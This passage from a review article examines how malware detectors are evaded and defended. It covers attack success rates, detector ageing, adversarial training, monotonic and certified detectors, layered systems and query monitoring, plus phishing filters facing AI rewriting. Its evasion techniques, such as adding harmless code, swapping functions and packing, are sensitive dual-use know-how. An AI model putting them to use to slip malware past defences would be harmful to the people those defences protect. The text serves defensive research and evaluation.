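| AT-MaxMA | – | 23.32% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 36.34% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

In tests by PAD-SMA's developers, 15 attacks had success rates below 16.55%, even with no limit on changes. The new attack reached 94.56%. Much of the difference may come from how carefully researchers ran the attacks, because an older method reached 79.90% when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave it 10,000 steps and their improved rounding.

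The best defence depended on how much the attacker could change. AT-MaxMA did better with up to 10 or 50 changes, while PAD-SMA did slightly better with no limit. Both would be impractical for the company with a million files, where PAD-SMA's false-positive rate would produce about 104,000 false alarms.

These results show that the earlier tests missed the worst case, but not that 94.56% of real malware could evade PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed lists of features and didn't build any working apps. They also split apps from 2011 to 2018 at random, so the test doesn't show how well the defences would work against newer malware.

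### Drift and attacks together

Researchers usually study ageing detectors and deliberate evasion separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) studies them together, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on apps from one year and tested them on apps from later years, with and without an attack. They also tried retraining on all the data up to a given year. Some classifiers used static features (the permissions and message types an app declares), and others used counts of the system calls an app makes while running. The attack altered these features using a simple substitute model.

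Accuracy under attack fell further below its level for same-year training and test data as the gap between the two grew. The correlation between the gap and the drop in accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.76. The table shows accuracy across the tests.

| Features and test device | Not updated, no attack | Not updated, attacked | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7% | 49.8% | 82.7% | 56.3% |
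| Static, phone | 86.1% | 59.6% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Behaviour, emulator | 74.3% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Behaviour, phone | 78.2% | 77.3% | 69.3% | 66.6% |

The correlation alone doesn't show that old detectors are easier to attack, because accuracy under attack also falls when ordinary accuracy falls. When detectors used behavioural features and weren't updated, the attack reversed no more than 0.3% of correct verdicts, so nearly all of the decline must have come from ordinary ageing. There is better evidence that detectors using static features become easier to attack as they age, because their accuracy under attack sometimes fell faster than their ordinary accuracy.

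Retraining slightly improved the classifiers that used static features but made the behavioural ones worse, perhaps because the older data no longer resembled current apps. *REPLICANT* (2026) also found that updating a detector with new samples restored much of its ordinary performance but barely reduced how often attacks succeeded.

A second attack in the longitudinal study had a success rate of 0%, but this doesn't show that the classifiers were robust. For static features, the step that converted the attack's output into valid values removed every change, so the classifiers received unaltered apps. The researchers found this by measuring the changes before and after conversion. They didn't build working apps, and they describe their results as associations rather than proof that drift makes detectors easier to attack.

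### An evaluation report for a fictional detector

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its Windows malware detector with a new one called Heron. Both are fictional and use static analysis. A useful evaluation report would state the conditions of the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The features and defences of each detector, but not its weights or training files |
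| Query budget | 1,000 scores per file |
| Permitted changes | Adding content that never runs and altering descriptive fields; files may grow by up to 10% |
| Function check | Three sandbox runs before and after; every action common to the original runs must occur again |
| False-positive rate | Thresholds set for 0.1% on harmless files from January and February 2026 |
| Dates | Training files from 2024 and 2025; test files from March to June 2026 |
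| Files attacked | 500 malicious test files that both detectors caught unaltered |

It would then give the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Result | Heron | Current detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files flagged, out of 100,000 | 104 (0.08–0.12%) | 98 (0.08–0.12%) |
| Unaltered malware caught, out of 2,000 | 1,800 (89–91%) | 1,760 (87–89%) |
| Altered files that passed, out of 500 | 200 (36–44%) | 165 (29–37%) |
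| Altered files that passed and still worked, out of 500 | 100 (16–24%) | 150 (26–34%) |

The intervals come from a standard approximation, where p is the measured share and n the number of files:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The intervals cover only the chance variation in which files were tested. If many of the files belong to the same few families, the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also can't account for a better attack that nobody has tried, so Heron's 20% is an estimate of what this attack achieved, not a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

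Under these conditions, Heron is the better choice, because 20% of altered files got past it and still worked, compared with 30% for the current detector. If the company didn't check whether the files still worked, it would see that 40% got past Heron and 33% got past the current detector, and it would keep the current one. The attacker had to make larger changes to get files past Heron, and these changes broke half of the files that got through.

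Leaving out the query budget could also lead the company to choose the wrong detector. Suppose that with 10,000 queries per file instead of 1,000, the share of files that pass and still work rises to 45% for Heron and 35% for the current detector. Heron would then be better only if the company can limit how often outsiders test files against it.

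## Which defences make evasion harder, and what do they cost?

Developers can make evasion harder by changing the detector or the system around it. Most of these defences reduce accuracy or speed, and each works against only some changes to an input.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. *REPLICANT*, which applies the method to Android malware, expresses the goal as a min-max problem. With θ for the detector's weights, it is:

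minimise over θ: the average over all training files (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label of file x, Δ(x) is the set of altered versions an attacker could make, f is the detector, and L measures how wrong its output is. The inner part finds the altered version that the detector gets most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that error. Suppose a malicious app has three possible versions, with detector errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0. Ordinary training might include only the version with an error of 0.1, while adversarial training trains the detector on the one with an error of 2.0.

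A real program has far too many possible versions to test, so developers use an attack to search for ones that evade the detector. If the attack misses a weakness, the detector won't learn to correct it.

The attack in *REPLICANT* uses reinforcement learning to choose pieces of code from harmless apps and add them to malicious ones. To harden a detector, the researchers trained a new attacker against it, with full access to its scores, then added the altered apps to the training data and retrained the detector. They did this 15 times. For comparison, they hardened other copies of the detectors with the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the most effective pieces of code for one app at a time. The table shows averages for seven detectors.

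| Detectors trained on | Success of the learned attack | Success of the older attack | F1 score in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 0.773 |
| The learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.748 |

Training on the learned attack also protected the detectors against the older attack, which they had not been trained on. On average, it protected them better than training on the older attack did. This is likely because the learned attacker tries many combinations while it is still learning, whereas the older attack keeps reusing a few. However, the older attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of the seven detectors.

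The protection didn't carry over to new kinds of change. In another test, the researchers limited both the learned attack and the detectors' hardening to half of the available pieces of code, and the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker could use all the pieces against the same detectors, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. A detector hardened this way needs further training whenever attackers find new material to add.

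Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary detection. Their average F1 score in the first month was 0.804 without hardening, and training on the learned attack lowered it by nearly 0.06. One detector's score fell from 0.787 to 0.608, while another's didn't fall.

Routine updates can undo some of the protection. When the researchers updated hardened detectors each month with 400 new apps, an attacker's average success rate over three years was 19.4%, compared with 0.1% without updates. Adding a round of new attacks to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost the same ordinary performance as updating without hardening. But the attacker in this test never adapted to the updated detectors, and one who did would probably succeed more often.

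In the experiments, the researchers also calculated how each piece of code would change an app's features instead of building and running every altered app. Scano and colleagues found that transplanted code often breaks apps, so real attacks might succeed less often than attacks did in the experiments.

The main drawback of adversarial training for detectors that read raw bytes is the computing time. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues left it out of their comparison of Windows detectors for this reason. The fastest method they found in earlier work took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months. By comparison, the EMBER trees trained in four minutes once the features had been extracted.

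### Detectors that additions can't fool

Many attacks on malware detectors only add things to a program, because removing something might break it. A monotonic detector's score never falls when a feature's value rises, so an attacker who can only raise feature values cannot lower the score.

In the earlier three-feature example, the detector flagged scores above 2, and an attacker got a password stealer past it by adding 20 text strings, each of which lowered the score by 0.1. A monotonic detector can't use negative weights, so suppose its developer sets that weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged:

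score = 0.5 × functions + 0.2 × size

The password stealer has 6 networking functions and a size of 5, so it now scores 4.0. Adding the strings makes the file slightly larger and raises the score to 4.2.

The developer can no longer use a large number of strings as evidence that a program is harmless, though. A harmless photo editor with 4 networking functions, 30 strings and a size of 5 used to score 0, but now scores 3.0. To avoid flagging it, the developer raises the threshold to 3.6. The password stealer still scores above that, but another malicious program with 4 networking functions, 2 strings and a size of 5 also scores 3.0. The monotonic detector therefore misses this program, which the original detector caught with a score of 2.8.

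The attacker can also still remove functions from the malware. The password stealer needs only five of its six networking functions, and without the sixth it scores 3.5 and passes.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let φ be the step that computes a program's features, f the detector's score and τ its threshold. Suppose that every change available to the attacker leaves each feature the same or higher, and that f never falls when features rise. Then for any program P and any altered version P′ that the attacker can make from it:

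if f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

They also proved that, conversely, any detector that no permitted change can fool is equivalent to a monotonic detector with suitably processed features. The proof doesn't show how to find those features or guarantee that a detector using them would be accurate.

The theorem holds however much the attacker adds, but only if additions can't lower any feature. Many EMBER features don't meet this condition. For example, EMBER records each character's share of a file's text, and an attacker can reduce one character's share by adding other characters. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions.

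The detectors were trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows files and tested on malware from 550 families that weren't in the training data. Eight attacks were then run on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The last column shows the share of these files that stayed detected under every attack.

| Detector | Features | AUROC | Stayed detected |
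|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | EMBER | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Decision trees | The 40 chosen features | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | The 40 chosen features | 0.762 | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 0.930 | 96.0% |

Only the fourth detector has the guarantee, and its AUROC of 0.762 is too low for practical use. Choosing features carefully gave nearly all of the measured protection and reduced detection performance much less. However, the ordinary trees with the 40 features might do worse against an attacker with more than a minute per file, while the fourth detector's guarantee would still hold. The second row shows that making the model monotonic doesn't help if attackers can lower its features.

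ERDALT is designed to recover some of the lost accuracy by learning suitable features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the original falls and the count of the replacement rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns combinations like this sum and passes them to a monotonic neural network. An ordinary neural network on the same features did worse, with an AUROC of 0.916 and 82.0% of files still detected.

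Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only "empirically robust", because it learns from the attacks it has seen. Its robustness would be guaranteed if training covered every possible change and each change affected every program's features in the same way. A simpler method did better in their tests. They discarded every feature that any example attack had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.952, and no attack succeeded against it. But the example and test attacks seem to have come from the same software package, so the results don't show how well either method would handle a new kind of change.

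The guarantee for the 40 features also does not cover some changes that real attackers make. Someone with the source code can remove imported functions or rewrite the program to need fewer of them. Packing can shorten the import list even without the source code. If attackers learn to lower any feature in the set, the developer has to remove that feature and retrain the detector.

### Voting over damaged copies

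Certified robustness usually means a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict. One way to get this proof is smoothing, where a detector classifies many damaged versions of an input and returns the most common verdict. If the attacker has changed only a little of the input, most of the versions will be unaffected.

DRSM, an early defence for malware detectors, splits a file into parts and classifies each one separately. Suppose 9 of 12 parts look malicious. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch no longer than a part can affect at most two neighbouring parts, so at least 7 still look malicious and the file is still classified as malware. But an attacker who changes bytes throughout the file can affect every part. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that many published attacks don't keep to a single stretch.

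One defence covers inserted, deleted and replaced bytes anywhere in the file. It makes many copies of the file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each, and classifies the copies with a version of MalConv trained on such copies.

The guarantee follows from the chance that the deletions remove all of the attacker's changes. Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of being deleted and an attacker has replaced 100 bytes. The deletions will remove all 100 from about 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 60.6% of the copies. The attack doesn't change those copies, so it can affect at most 39.4% of the votes. If 98% of the copies of the original file looked malicious, at least 58.6% still will.

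In general, if v is the winning share of the vote on the original file and p is the chance of deleting each byte, the verdict can't change as long as the attacker changes no more than this number of bytes, rounded down:

r = log(1.5 − v) / log p

The table gives the result for a deletion rate of 99.5%.

| Share of copies that look malicious | Guaranteed number of changed bytes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 21 |
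| 80% | 71 |
| 90% | 101 |
| 98% | 130 |
| 100% | 138 |

There are too many possible copies to check them all, so the method classifies a sample of about a thousand and uses a cautious estimate of v. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, but not with certainty.

Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but leaves less of the file for the detector to analyse. Huang and colleagues got the following results on one collection of Windows files.

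| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

On a second collection, accuracy fell much further, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%. Developers can also extend the guarantee for malware by weakening it for harmless files, which attackers have little reason to disguise. This increased the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without further loss of accuracy.

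A guarantee of 137 bytes would still cover some useful attacks. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of signatures and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could defeat most of those signatures by changing fewer than 128 bytes. But 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of a typical file in their tests. Some attacks in *EXE-Bench* inserted several megabytes, and one megabyte is more than 7,000 times the guaranteed amount.

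Smoothing may still help beyond the guaranteed limit, but the evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues tried six attacks with no limit on changes, and four of them succeeded less often against their method than against any other method tested. In *EXE-Bench*, smoothing made the most robust neural network less robust. Its robustness score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.79 to 0.61 with random deletion and to 0.58 when it voted on fixed-size parts. Two weaker networks improved, but neither scored above 0.2.

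Ponte and colleagues suggest that voting helped attackers who had inserted material from harmless programs, because many of the copies or parts then contained mostly harmless content. The researchers tested the smoothed detectors only with files designed to evade other models, because direct attacks would have taken too much computing time, so the smoothed detectors might do even worse against an attacker who targets them directly.

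Random deletion is also slow because the detector has to classify many copies of each file. Judging by the speed scores in *EXE-Bench*, it increased the time per file from about 0.02 seconds to 3 seconds for the best network, even with only 100 copies. Voting on separate parts was slightly faster than ordinary classification when it split the file into parts of a fixed size or into a fixed number of parts. Two other versions, including one that picked the parts at random, were slower.

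### Newer guarantees

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) extended random deletion by adjusting the deletion rate to the input's length, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classified correctly. They tested it on four language tasks but not on malware. The median guarantee covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered ones.

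An improvement of thirty orders of magnitude corresponds to only a handful of extra word changes, because the number of possible texts grows extremely fast with each edit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million ways to change one word of a 20-word sentence. The improvement may protect against a few swapped words, but not against a language model that rewrites the whole message.

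In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to files' EMBER features instead of their bytes. Their detector blanks out some groups of features, adds random noise to some of the others and repeats this 50 times. In one example, 90 of 100 noisy versions look malicious. After allowing for sampling error, they put the true share at 78% or more and calculate a guaranteed distance of 0.23. This distance is between lists of features, so it is little help in working out how many bytes an attacker could change. Unless the features have been rescaled, adding a single text string to a file would exceed the limit, because it would raise the string count by 1.

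The guarantee is also doubtful, because its formula comes from a method that adds noise to every feature, while Giri and colleagues add it to only some. Their tests show little benefit against real attacks. When software automatically rewrote the malware, the unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The gap became large only when the researchers added random noise, which is a poor substitute for changes that an attacker chooses.

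### What each layer of a detector stops

A product can also protect a vulnerable model by combining it with other checks, such as behaviour monitoring. Ponte and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy, speed and robustness in a layered Windows detector. Their detector first compares a file with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless files. If nothing matches, decision trees score the file's static features. The last layer runs the file in an emulator that imitates Windows, and a neural network classifies the recorded behaviour.

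Emulation took about 8.1 seconds per file, compared with 0.26 seconds for extracting static features. In the standard design, every file that the first two layers haven't identified as malware or recognised as harmless goes to the emulator. These files include most harmless software. In the faster designs, the trees can also clear a file, and only files with uncertain scores go on to the emulator. The table compares three of the designs, with thresholds set for about 1% false positives.

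| Design | Time per file | Training | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 seconds or more | Over 100 hours | Best against most attacks |
| Only uncertain files emulated, full training data | About a tenth of that | Over 100 hours | Close to the standard design |
| Only uncertain files emulated, reduced training data | About a tenth of that | Fastest | Weakest |

The fastest version of the third design still caught about 96% of unaltered malware. A company that tested only ordinary accuracy and speed would probably choose it, although it was the easiest to evade. Its trees could clear files over a wide range of scores, so an attacker who got past them often avoided emulation. Its behaviour model, which was trained on as few as 3,373 reports, stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it.

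In the standard design, signatures stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know about them. The share fell to about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided adding anything that matched them. This protection therefore depends on secrecy, which is hard to maintain for signatures stored on customers' computers.

Altered files also slowed the system down. They were larger, and those that the first two layers could not clearly classify had to go through the emulator. An attacker might overload the service by submitting many such files, even if none evades detection.

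The attacks targeted only the signatures and the trees. Unlike the attack by Digregorio and colleagues, none of them changed a program's behaviour, and the researchers didn't test packing separately. The detector may therefore be less robust than the results suggest. The behaviour model was less accurate than the trees on ordinary files, so a better one might make the last layer more useful.

A detector can also send uncertain cases to human analysts. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) tests a system that decides automatically only when several measures of confidence and novelty suggest that the verdict is reliable. It decided 93.12% of cases automatically and was right in 99.86% of those. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 files a day would still have to check nearly 6,900 of them further. An attacker can also try to make the system classify a malicious file as harmless with high confidence,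 and if this works, no analyst will see the file.

### Watching for attackers who test variants

In many attacks, the attacker must submit one altered file after another and learn from the verdicts. If a customer submits dozens of nearly identical files within an hour, the service can block the account or stop returning verdicts. Nti describes MalProtect, a defence that looks for several signs of such an attack, including similarity between files. Its developers report lower evasion rates, including against attackers who knew about the defence.

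This works best against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of tests. *REPLICANT* needs far fewer, because the attacker first learns on a practice detector. The researchers tried 1,764 combinations of practice and target detectors, with at most 20 tests per app. The attack evaded detection 78.8% of the time, using an average of 7.4 tests per app. When the practice detector matched the target in type, features and training period, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, with an average of 3.6 tests. The attacker saw only whether the target labelled the app malicious, so hiding the detector's scores wouldn't have prevented the attack.

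A limit low enough to stop such an attacker would also affect honest customers. A software company may submit seven versions of its own app in a day while fixing a bug. Attackers can also avoid the limit by spreading their tests over several accounts, or by testing a product on a computer that isn't connected to the vendor's servers.

Even a perfect monitoring system couldn't stop an attacker who never tests apps on the target detector. In the experiment, 43.3% of apps altered only against the practice detector evaded the target on the first attempt.

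### Using different or changing models

A company can make an attacker's practice detectors less useful by training its own detector in an unusual way or by switching between several detectors. Nti mentions StratDef, which builds a set of models and chooses among them strategically, so an attacker can't be sure which one will classify a file.

The *REPLICANT* experiments give some idea of how much it helps defenders when an attacker's practice detector differs from the target, although they didn't test a detector that changes during an attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each kind of difference.

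| Difference between practice detector and target | Apps altered in advance | Attacker who adapts to verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same type, features and training period | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Different type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Different features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Different type, features and period | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Differences between models made evasion harder, but even when everything differed, an attacker with up to 20 tests still succeeded nearly three quarters of the time. The most unusual target, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning, was much harder to evade. When everything differed, only 4.2% of apps altered in advance evaded it, though an attacker who adapted to its verdicts succeeded 41.1% of the time.

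The models in a set therefore need to differ in substance, not only in their random starting points. The company also has to train and update every model. If the system chooses between them at random, the same file may get different verdicts on different days, which makes a customer's complaint about a false alarm harder to investigate.

### Content filters that face rewriting

Adversarial training also works for text. A developer can have several language models rephrase known phishing emails and add the results to the training data. The tests by Eskandarian and colleagues suggest that such examples can help a great deal, as long as the developer also keeps the older ones.

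As with Android apps, the training may not prepare a filter for kinds of change missing from its examples. Chen and colleagues found that detection varied greatly with the language model and the rewriting method, so a developer has to keep adding examples from new models and methods. The examples should also include harmless emails rewritten by AI. Otherwise the filter may learn to treat polished writing as a sign of phishing and flag legitimate emails from the many people who use AI to write them.

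Filters offer a more lasting defence when they use evidence that attackers can't change by rewording an email. Malware detectors benefit for much the same reason from features whose values attackers can't lower. Suppose a filter flags emails that score above 1. A link that doesn't match the claimed sender adds 4 points, and the developer has limited the effect of the wording to between −2 and 3 points. An email with a mismatched link then scores at least 2, so the filter flags it however many innocent words the attacker adds.

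But the same rule would flag a genuine company newsletter whose links go through an outside mailing service, however ordinary its wording. The developer can exempt well-known mailing services, but phishers can open accounts with those too. Attackers can also avoid the mismatch by hijacking a real account, as in the campaign that Microsoft blocked in August 2025, or by asking only for a reply. For such messages, the filter has to rely on the account's history and the request itself.

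Detectors of AI-written text can't use such evidence unless the text carries a watermark, so they depend much more on training with rewritten examples. RADAR, for example, was trained against a paraphrasing model, which seems to have made it consistent when text is reworded repeatedly, but not accurate enough to use.
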